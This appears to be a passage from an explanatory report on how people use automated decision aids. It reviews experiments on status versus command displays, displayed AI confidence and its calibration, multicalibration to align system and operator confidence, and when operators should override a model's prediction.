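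Both displays helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with neither. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. If it improves performance by G when it is right and reduces it by L when it is wrong, it helps on average only if its accuracy is above

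L / (G + L)

Suppose a status display adds 10 points to a pilot's score when it is right and subtracts 30 when it is wrong. It raises the average score only if it is right more than 75% of the time. A command display that also adds 10 points but subtracts 50 must be right more than 83% of the time. With equal benefits, the status display is the better choice at any accuracy below 100%. This is consistent with the experimenters' advice that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. If commands save valuable seconds, though, a very accurate command display could still be better.

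The difference may arise because a pilot can check a status report against other evidence, such as how the aircraft is handling, before deciding what to do. With a command, the pilot has to infer the diagnosis from the response it calls for. That is probably hardest in unfamiliar conditions, where the pilot has little experience to compare with the command.

The experiment tested wrong information in general and did not isolate the effect of a missing variable. For the delivery drone with no ice sensor, a status display might read "battery sufficient for this distance and payload". An operator who sees ice on the wings can tell that this message does not cover ice. A command display that reads "launch" does not show which factors were considered. A display could also list the variables that the model leaves out.

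### The human as a safeguard

Smith and colleagues describe the person who makes the final decision as the typical "safety valve" for brittle software. Engineers who rely on this safeguard need to know how often the person will reject a bad suggestion. They can easily overestimate that rate if they judge it by how well the person does without the software.

The Texas flight can illustrate the error, although the groups are too small for reliable rates. Pilots who saw the poor suggestion at once accepted it 40% of the time, while pilots who sketched their own routes chose that route 10% of the time. Suppose a route planner makes a poor suggestion on 5% of flights. If pilots see its suggestions at once and accept 40% of the poor ones, 2% of all flights will follow a poor suggestion. An engineer who relied on the 10% rate might expect only 0.5%, a quarter as many.

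The pilot would still stop 60% of the poor suggestions, but the engineer was wrong to treat the pilot's errors as independent of the tool's. How well pilots catch poor suggestions also doesn't seem to depend on experience in any simple way, since Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying experience.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines receive route suggestions from an AI program called Flyways and decide case by case whether to use them, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, they accepted 32% of the suggestions, Aerospace America reports.

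Dispatchers who turn down two thirds of the suggestions aren't approving everything, but that rate alone doesn't measure how well they catch bad ones. They could be rejecting good routes for lack of time and accepting bad routes that look efficient. To judge the safeguard, an airline would need separate acceptance rates for good and poor suggestions. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' third group exercised some judgment, accepting a reasonable suggestion 9 times out of 10 on the first flight and a poor one 4 times out of 10 on the Texas flight.

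### Does it help to plan first?

If an early suggestion distorts people's thinking, hiding it until they have made their own plan may help. Hayes and colleagues report that in the 1997 study, brittle advice seemed to do less harm when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. The pilots' results give little support for this. Of the 10 pilots who had to ask for a suggestion, and so could explore first, 3 chose the eastern route, compared with 4 of the 10 who saw the suggestion at once.

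Hayes and colleagues tested the remedy directly in military planning. Their program, Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might position its forces, given the planner's assumptions. Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force each worked through three scenarios, and two evaluators scored their lists from 1 to 10. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

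Each participant used a different procedure for each scenario:

1. They made their own list, then saw Weasel's and chose one list or the other.
2. They made their own list, then saw Weasel's and could revise their own.
3. They saw Weasel's list before making their own.

Hayes and colleagues say in one passage that three participants repeated Weasel's omission, but in others that five did. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand. Four of the five had made their own list first, so planning first didn't prevent the error.

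However, this isn't good evidence that planning first makes things worse. Two of the three procedures began with the participant's own list, so in a balanced design about 12 of the 18 people would have planned first on this scenario. That makes the comparison roughly 4 of 12 against 1 of 6, which is far too little data to favour either order. The first procedure also made people accept or reject Weasel's list as a whole, so anyone who preferred its list had to accept the omission too.

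Three of the five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 other participants. Expertise may therefore offer little protection against this error, but the numbers are very small.

Weasel's incomplete list did not lower the average quality of the participants' lists. Across all the scenarios, Weasel improved quality, mainly for the less experienced planners. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of options may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation like the eastern route. A planner can add a missing option to a list, but a pilot has to recognise that the recommended route is bad and find another.

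Layton and colleagues propose two other remedies. The tool could show the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to compare them, or it could warn pilots when a route comes close to a developing storm. They caution that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. The warning would also help only with dangers the designers had thought of.

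## How operators read a displayed confidence figure

In the flight-planning experiments, the tool suggested a route without indicating how far to trust it. A confidence estimate beside each suggestion could help people accept good suggestions and question bad ones. Experiments on this idea have had mixed results, partly because some displayed figures matched the accuracy of the advice better than others.

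### An icing aid that knew when it was unreliable

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a planned aircraft system in which a neural network estimates how badly ice is affecting the flight. In one comparison they cite from the experiment on status and command displays, pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid must be right more than 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it causes, and this one was right 70% of the time. The designers therefore wanted pilots to see how reliable the system was at each moment.

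McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of an icing aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its continually updated confidence and had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also better at judging the aid's accuracy, and more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working.

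Bragg and colleagues include a reliability display in their design but don't explain how the software would calculate the figure. In the 2006 experiment, at least, the aid's confidence figure tracked its accuracy well. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and 25% of low-confidence ones.

Advice that is right only 25% of the time can be very useful to someone who knows how often it is right. If the aid chooses between ice on the wings and ice on the tail, the diagnosis it rejects is right the other 75% of the time. With equal numbers of high- and low-confidence trials, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57% of the time, and one who chose the other diagnosis whenever confidence was low would be right 82% of the time. Pilots commonly reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence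 advice, which meant they also rejected it when it was right.

This is good evidence for displaying a figure that tracks accuracy. But the overall stall rate doesn't show whether the display helped or hurt in the 11% of high-confidence trials where the aid was wrong, which are the more important cases for unmodeled factors.

### When showing confidence made no difference

The 2024 study had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as a ground robot and a small aircraft, for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labeled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training, accurately, that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60% of the time.

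| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Program "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Program "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The students used the confidence information, because they agreed with the program more often when it showed high confidence. But this made them better at accepting correct advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They chose the right vehicle about 84% of the time without the confidence information and 85% with it.

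In practice missions without the program, the students had been right about 83% of the time. If they had followed every highly confident recommendation and otherwise relied on their own judgment, they would have scored only about 86% or 87%. Low confidence from the icing aid was a much stronger warning.

The program's mistakes resemble the drone's failure to account for ice. When it recommended the wrong vehicle, it had missed a relevant factor, such as rain on the route, or miscalculated its effect. Students could see the factor on their maps, yet they caught only 64% of the mistakes when the program displayed high confidence (90%), compared with 74% when it displayed moderate confidence. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels to missions at random, so harder missions are unlikely to explain the gap. The 90% figure, though accurate, made students less likely to act on what their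 maps showed.

For half the missions, the display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which factors it had counted, so students had the information they needed to spot a missing factor. Among students who saw no confidence information, this raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, but raised rejection of wrong advice only from 72% to 73%.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews earlier results, which are also mixed. Showing an aid's certainty didn't help people judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", did help in experiments where people worked on a second task at the same time. People who are too busy to check the advice may benefit more from a confidence figure.

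The quality of the underlying forecast also matters. In a test of a tool that displayed the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path, operators' Brier scores were 41% better with the most accurate version than with no tool, but only 7% better with the version closest to current forecasts (*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*). The operators' own estimates were still much less well calibrated than the tool's.

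A displayed figure can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions. The ratings averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, a small but statistically clear difference. An operator who feels surer may look less carefully for anything the system has missed, though the experiment didn't test that.

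### Can people tell that the figure is too high?

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photo showed: New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants labeled ten photos to get used to the AI, answered questions about it, and then labeled 30 more. Nobody learned which answers were correct.

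Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, slightly fewer than if they had guessed at random among the three possible answers. Most thought its confidence was about right.

The AI's overconfidence increased misuse, meaning that people followed wrong advice, from 28% of the relevant cases with the calibrated AI to 41% with the overconfident one. It also reduced the gain in people's accuracy over their first guesses from 11.9 percentage points to 7.2.

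The low detection rate reflects the participants' situation more than their abilities. They could compare the AI only with their own guesses, and people working alone got just 65% of these photos right. Even knowing the correct answers to the first ten photos wouldn't have helped much, because an AI that is right 80% of the time still gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% with reasonable certainty takes about 140 cases with known outcomes. Many operators of real systems also face a moderate error in the displayed figure and have few known outcomes to check it against.

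### What happened when people were told

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people in advance whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. The participants also learned whether each of their first ten answers was right, and how accurate the AI had been.

| With the overconfident AI | Not told | Told, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
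| Misuse rate | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 73% | 80% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced misuse but increased disuse, in which people reject correct advice. The small difference in how much accuracy improved could easily be due to chance. People lost trust in the AI's answers, although it was exactly as accurate as before. They should only have subtracted 10 points from its displayed confidence.

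The warning's wording may have contributed, since its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Everyone who got the warning also got feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A warning that gave the actual size of the error might work better.

### Learning from outcomes

People can correct a misleading figure if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants said whether the AI was right 50 times, and found out immediately after each answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

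| AI's confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within a few minutes. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people in that group never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

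Li and Steyvers describe each person's reading of the figure with a formula of the same form as Platt scaling:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × (log-odds of displayed confidence)

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each outcome, the model adjusts both in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, the average b was 0.60 and the average w was 0.69. Someone with those values would read a displayed 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 95% as 93%. A typical newcomer therefore takes a high figure nearly at face value but thinks a low figure understates the AI's chance of being right. Individuals differ widely from these averages.

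The task was unusually easy to learn from. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have scored 97%, feedback was immediate, and the error stayed the same throughout. In drone operation the error can change with the seasons, so an operator who learns in autumn to trust a displayed "95%" will be misled in winter.

Even after a winter of feedback, the operator could learn only to read a displayed 95% as 80%, the winter average. The operator could not use the displayed figure alone to distinguish icy flights from ice-free ones.

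### People who reject a confident system

Some people do not follow an AI's confident judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, some of which were partly false. A fictitious AI rated each account on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants marked their own judgment on an identical slider. The AI was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other.

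People placed their answers an average of 19 points closer to "truth" on the 100-point scale when the AI classified an account as a lie, but moved only 5 points towards "lie" when it classified one as true. The higher the AI's confidence that someone was lying, the further people moved from its judgment. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to the accurate AI when its confidence was higher. They suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone, and that many overrate their own ability to detect lies.

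The measure exaggerates the rejection. Someone who ignores the AI and always leaves the slider in the middle will be about 5 points away from its least confident judgments and 45 points away from its most confident ones, so the deviation grows with the AI's confidence even though the person isn't reacting to it. For the accurate AI, the average size of the deviation, ignoring its direction, didn't differ between confidence levels. This suggests that people's answers partly followed the AI's confidence.

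Their corrections still lowered performance when the AI was accurate. The AI's judgments had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating lies from truths, but people who saw those judgments scored only 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

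A system's reputation also affects how people act on its confidence figure. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a target in radar images that appeared for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present, and this figure matched how often targets were present. On poor images, when the aid's confidence was 75%, a target was present on 18 of 24 trials. Students reported one on 20.3 trials if they had read that the aid was highly advanced, but on 17.8 if they had read that it was obsolete.

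The students also made more false alarms as the aid's confidence rose. In clear images with no target, they reported one 26% of the time when the aid was 25% confident and 63% of the time when it was 75% confident. When targets are more common, it makes sense to report one on weaker evidence, which means missing fewer targets but making some extra false alarms. Spain and Bliss, though, count the increase in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence.

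### What do readers think the figure covers?

All these experiments measure how people respond to a confidence figure, but they show much less about what people think it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence as labels or percentages.

Some interviewees took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

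These meanings lead to different actions. Suppose a chatbot gives ten facts about a drug with "90% confidence". Someone who thinks this means nine of the ten facts are right will look for the error, while someone who thinks the whole answer has a 90% chance of being right may not look at all. Someone who assumes the system has checked its work will think the figure reflects evidence from outside the model, which it may not.

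Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but a few objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. Interviews with eight people can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users of AI. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer, and looking for more information online was among the most common. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources slightly changed what people thought of a chatbot's response at first. The effect disappeared once they learned whether the response was correct, so it may persist when people never find out.

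Even with training and experience on the job, operators may not know what a figure covers. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed hotline workers who used a risk model's score in their daily work but were unsure what information the model had. Such a worker can't tell whether the score already includes a worrying detail from the phone call. Raising the estimate could therefore count the detail twice, while leaving the estimate unchanged could ignore it.

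An operator who assumes the drone's 95% accounts for ice is mistaken about which causes the figure covers. Applying a 90% coverage guarantee to a single case is a different mistake, about which group of cases the guarantee describes, so correcting one wouldn't necessarily correct the other.

### Causes missing from a list

A 1978 experiment suggests that people underestimate what a display leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures in each branch.

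With the full diagram, people assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, to which the first group had assigned 39% of failures. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. With the other three named branches removed instead, the share should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%.

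Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still visible. In the first shortened diagram, the combined share for the battery, fuel system and engine rose from 53% to 86%. Professional mechanics also underestimated the missing causes, so knowledge of cars wasn't enough to prevent the error.

Hirt and Castellan challenged this interpretation in 1988, arguing that people may redefine the remaining branches to include some of the missing causes. For example, someone who can't find a branch for the starting system may count a faulty starter under "battery", which raises the battery's share even though the person hasn't forgotten about starters. This could explain some of the shift, but it less easily explains why people would put vandalism under "engine".

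Tversky and Koehler's 1994 support theory offers a broader explanation, which is that people judge an event to be more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. "All other problems" lists none, so people underestimate its probability.

An operator who reads that the drone checked its battery, distance and payload may underestimate the risk from everything else for the same reason. But the 1978 participants were dividing up the causes of a known failure, and they did not see a probability produced by a machine. The finding about car diagrams plausibly extends to confidence figures, but this still needs to be tested directly.

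### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people read a model's probability as unconditional, meaning that it already allows for the chance that the model's assumptions fail. The closest evidence comes from Li and Steyvers's experiment, in which newcomers treated high confidence as roughly the chance that the AI was right. They had no reason to suspect that the AI had left anything out, and no other information to compare its confidence with.

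A direct test would be fairly simple. Two groups could see the drone's 95% confidence figure, a forecast of a 20% chance of icing, and a record showing that one in five icy flights arrives. Only one group would learn that the drone's software has no variable for ice. Both groups would estimate the chance that the flight arrives, which is 80% if the 95% applies only to ice-free flights.

If the informed group answered about 80% and the other group about 95%, people would be assuming that the software had already accounted for the ice, and telling them what the figure covers should help. If both groups answered about 95%, the more likely problem would be that people don't know how to combine the figure with the forecast, or don't try, so the software would have to do it for them. If both answered about 80%, people would already be treating the figure as conditional, and the worry about misreading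 would be largely unfounded, at least for a risk as obvious as ice.

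## When the operator knows something the system does not

An operator who understands exactly what a confidence figure covers still has to combine it with whatever else they know, because even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead someone who has information the system lacks.

### A treatment threshold

Hullman and colleagues analyse this problem using a binary diagnosis, where Y = 1 means that the patient is ill. The system's estimate is calibrated over its inputs, X. The doctor also has private information W, such as something the patient said. The best decision depends on P(Y = 1 | X, W), but the system can only estimate P(Y = 1 | X).

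Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed case does 8 units of harm and a needless treatment does 2. If the chance of illness is p, withholding treatment does 8p units of harm on average and treating does 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 20%, so the doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 20%.

Suppose some patients look grey and clammy. The doctor can see this, but nobody enters it in the record. The table shows two groups of 100 patients. In each group, the system reports the same risk for everyone, and that risk is correct for the group as a whole.

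| Displayed risk | Risk with the symptom | Risk without it | Cost of following the figure | Cost of treating only patients with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% (10 patients) | 10% (90 patients) | 120 | 80 |
| 24% | 70% (20 patients) | 12.5% (80 patients) | 152 | 92 |

A doctor who follows the 15% figure treats nobody and misses six ill patients who looked ill, while one who follows the 24% figure treats all 100 patients, although most are below the threshold.

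The loss is greatest when the private information fully reveals the outcome and the system's inputs reveal nothing about it. With these penalties, the worst case is a system that reports 20% for everyone. A doctor who follows it loses 160 points per hundred patients, whether treating all of them or none, while a doctor who used the private information would lose nothing.

If the doctor knows how strongly the symptom is linked to the illness, Bayes' theorem gives the right correction:

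odds of illness = displayed odds × P(symptom | ill) / P(symptom | not ill)

Both probabilities must come from patients with the same displayed risk. Among 100 patients with a displayed risk of 15%, 6 of the 15 who are ill have the symptom (40%), compared with 4 of the 85 who are not ill (4.7%). The ratio of these two probabilities is 8.5, so having the symptom raises a patient's risk from 15% to 60%.

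The correction is right only if the system lacks the information. If the system had already used the symptom and reported 60%, applying the ratio again would count the symptom twice and give 93%.

### An impossibility theorem

Few doctors could quantify how much a patient's grey face adds to the risk. They are more likely to weigh a rough sense of worry against the displayed figure. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied how good an operator's decisions can be when made this way.

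In their model, the operator first forms a confidence h that the outcome will occur, on a scale with a few levels such as low, medium and high. The operator then sees the system's confidence b and decides whether to act. Besides calibration, the theorem uses two definitions:

- The operator's confidence is well ordered if the outcome is at least as common at each higher level of h. The operator doesn't need to give accurate percentages.
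- A policy for combining the two is monotone if a rise in either confidence, with everything else equal, never makes the operator less likely to act.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and the operator's confidence is well ordered, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy based on the operator's and the system's confidence.

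The proof includes a small case that fits the medical example. It can be illustrated with 600 patients, 100 in each combination that occurs. The table shows the share of each group that is ill.

| | System reports 30% | System reports 40% | System reports 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 10% | – | – |
| Doctor's confidence medium | 10% | 70% | – |
| Doctor's confidence high | 70% | 10% | 70% |

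The system is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 patients given a 40% chance of illness, for example, 80 are ill. Illness is also more common when the doctor is more confident of it, rising from 10% of patients at low confidence to 40% at medium and 50% at high. But among the patients the system gives 40%, those who worry the doctor more are much less likely to be ill. A harmless condition that resembles the disease could cause this by raising both the test result and the doctor's suspicion.

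With the same costs as before, the doctor should treat the three groups at 70% and not the three at 10%. No monotone policy can do that, because the doctor would have to treat patients with medium confidence and a 40% figure but not those with high confidence and the same figure.

| Policy | Whom the doctor treats | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| System's figure alone | Everyone | 720 |
| Doctor's confidence alone | Medium and high confidence | 620 |
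| Best monotone policy | High confidence at any figure, and medium confidence at 40% | 520 |
| Best policy using both | The three groups at 70% risk | 420 |

This problem can arise even when the system reports exactly the right risk for every value of its inputs, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things outside those inputs.

The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common or costly. It also does not justify hiding the figure, since in this example the best monotone policy costs less than using either confidence alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe monotone policies as rational, which is reasonable for a doctor who has no record of how the two confidences combine. A doctor who had the table of risks should use it. Even 420 may not be the lowest possible cost, because a single confidence level can leave out details that the doctor could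 have used.

### Aligning the two confidences

The remedy is to change the system's figures so that a monotone policy works. The system's confidence is perfectly aligned with the operator's if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Perfect alignment means that if both the doctor and the system are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, illness is at least as common in the first group. Some monotone policy is then optimal. Small violations do limited harm. With the costs above, if no violation exceeds 1 percentage point, the best monotone policy costs at most 0.11 points per patient more than the best policy of any kind. The largest violation in the table, however, is 60 percentage points.

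One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups at once instead of only on average. Researchers first proposed it to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Here, each group consists of the cases in which the operator had the same level of confidence. A hospital could do this as follows:

1. Doctors record their confidence for each patient before they see the system's figure.
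2. Once the outcomes are known, analysts separate the cases by the doctor's confidence.
3. Within each level, they sort the cases by the system's figure and divide them into bins of equal size.
4. For each new patient, the system displays the share of past patients who were ill in the matching bin.

The displayed figure is now right at every level of the doctor's confidence, so a higher figure always means a higher risk, even between patients at different levels. In the example, the system would display either 10% or 70% for each patient, and a doctor who treated everyone above 20% would reach the minimum cost of 420.

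The system still has no variable for a grey face, but the doctor's recorded confidence can provide some of that information. If doctors reported high confidence exactly when they saw the symptom, the 15% in the first example would become 60% for patients with the symptom and 10% for those without it. This works only for factors that operators notice and respond to, so ice on a wing that nobody looks at would not change the drone's figure.

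Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. Estimating a 20% risk to within 5 points takes about 250 cases, so four levels of confidence with five bins each would take about 5,000. The operator also has to commit to a confidence level first. The corrected figures may not suit a new doctor who says "high" more readily than the doctors in the data.

### Evidence from people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data from four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. They used 15,063 predictions from 471 Americans, who had stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. On all four tasks, people separated the two possible answers better after seeing it. They outperformed the AI by itself only on the city task, which also had the best alignment.

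That fits the theory, but four tasks can't establish it, and two of them fit badly. Alignment was much worse for incomes than for paintings (the largest violation was 30 points against 6), yet people fell less short of the AI on incomes. Their final AUROC was almost equal to the AI's 0.80 for incomes, but 0.82 against the AI's 0.87 for paintings.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this directly with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. The game picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the player saw 21 cards from the pile. The player guessed the picked card's colour, stated their confidence in the guess, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then revise both their guess and their confidence. Each player played 24 rounds and earned 12 pence for each final point.

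The AI was perfectly calibrated for all three groups of about 100 people. Each of its confidence estimates applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the estimate implied and one with fewer. One group saw fair samples of cards, another saw samples that exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of pile, and the third saw misleading samples, with too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. The largest alignment violation was 6 points with fair samples, 10 with exaggerated ones and 20 with misleading ones.

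Players in all groups behaved roughly as the theory assumes, choosing red more often when either confidence in red was higher. When a player's first guess was wrong (not the pile's majority colour), the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the group with misleading samples.

The theorem explains little of that gap. In every group, the best monotone policy would have done almost as well as the best policy of any kind, so players could have done well even with poor alignment. The researchers changed the alignment by changing the cards, so the players' own information also differed between the groups.

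A fourth group of 100 players provides a cleaner test of the remedy. They saw the same kind of misleading samples, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figures with data from 302 other people. This cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12. Players ended on the right colour about 2 percentage points more often, both when their first guess was right and when it was wrong, though the evidence for improvement after a wrong guess was weak. Multicalibration seems to help, but in this game it closed only a small part of the gap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from more calibration data or finer bins.

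Alignment may matter more for how quickly operators learn. An operator with 4 levels of confidence who sees figures from 1% to 100% faces 400 combinations, and without alignment each one may need its own decision. With perfect alignment, the operator only has to find one cut-off for each of the 4 levels. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare the total loss over T decisions while a learner is still finding the best policy. Without alignment, in the worst case, the loss grows at least in proportion to

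√(number of human levels × number of system levels × T)

With perfect alignment, the algorithm's loss grows no faster than √(number of human levels × T log T), regardless of how many different figures the system can display. In data from two earlier experiments, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even though alignment was imperfect. Both learners were algorithms, so we don't yet know whether people would learn faster too. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out every outcome, whatever the decision.

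### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overriding a statistical prediction. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula. A broken leg is rare, so it may never have appeared in the formula's data, but its effect is obvious.

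Meehl's work is also the starting point for the opposing view that people find too many broken legs. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a few studies. Hullman and colleagues find this unsurprising when the expert has no extra information and new cases resemble those the model was fitted to, because a well-fitted model then makes nearly the best use of the available information.

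People can also respond to things that have nothing to do with the case. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, cite evidence that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. A judge affected this way may depart from a formula for a reason that carries no information about the defendant.

Overriding a system can do harm even when some of the broken legs are real. Suppose a system's yes-or-no predictions are right 90% of the time in ordinary cases and 10% of the time when there is a broken leg. An operator reverses 100 predictions, 20 because of real broken legs and 80 because of false alarms. The 20 justified reversals gain 16 correct answers, and the other 80 lose 64. Although the operator has private information, the company would get 48 more correct answers if nobody overrode the system.

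### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study overrides in a real system. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, to help them decide which reports to investigate. Some inputs were wrong, often because the software returned zeros where the records held other values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones.

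The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterward their choices followed the recalculated score more closely. They didn't rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score in this range was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

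Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. These scores made little difference to workers' decisions except at the top of the scale, where the software labelled some reports as mandatory to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that shouldn't have had it.

This is good evidence that trained staff can protect against a faulty score, at least in one direction, but it doesn't show that they recognised the faults. A worker who relied more on the call and the records than on the score would also investigate more of the underestimated cases, because those families were at higher risk. The study was retrospective, and the fault didn't affect cases at random.

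The hotline is only partly a case of private information, because the workers could look up the correct values of the faulty inputs as well as hear the calls. Some of the scores they caught were therefore miscalculated, rather than sound but incomplete. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to the records helped, along with the workers' experience of making decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff who have always had a score might do worse.

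The hotline results are consistent with the studies in which formulas beat experts. The hotline workers had information that the software lacked or had wrong, while many of the experts in those studies probably had little or no such information.

### When an override is justified

Private information justifies an override if the system hasn't already used it and it would move the probability across the operator's threshold. Suppose the drone company launches only when the chance of arrival is at least 80%, and the drone reports 93.5%. The reported odds of arrival are about 14.4 to 1 and the threshold odds are 4 to 1, so the operator should cancel only for something at least 3.6 times as common before failed flights as before successful ones.

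Ice easily passes this test. In the earlier example, it was present on 16 of the 65 failed flights and 4 of the 935 successful ones, which makes it about 58 times as common before failures. Now suppose an operator has a bad feeling before 30% of failed flights and 20% of successful ones. The feeling is informative, but it is only 1.5 times as common before failures. It lowers the chance of success to 91%, so the operator should still launch.

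Real operators rarely have these frequencies, and knowing that the system lacks a factor doesn't supply them. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, prompts about missing factors changed how people used the model's predictions but didn't make people more accurate. Without frequencies, an operator can be most confident when the cause is physical and well understood, as with ice or a broken leg, and should be more cautious about a general impression.

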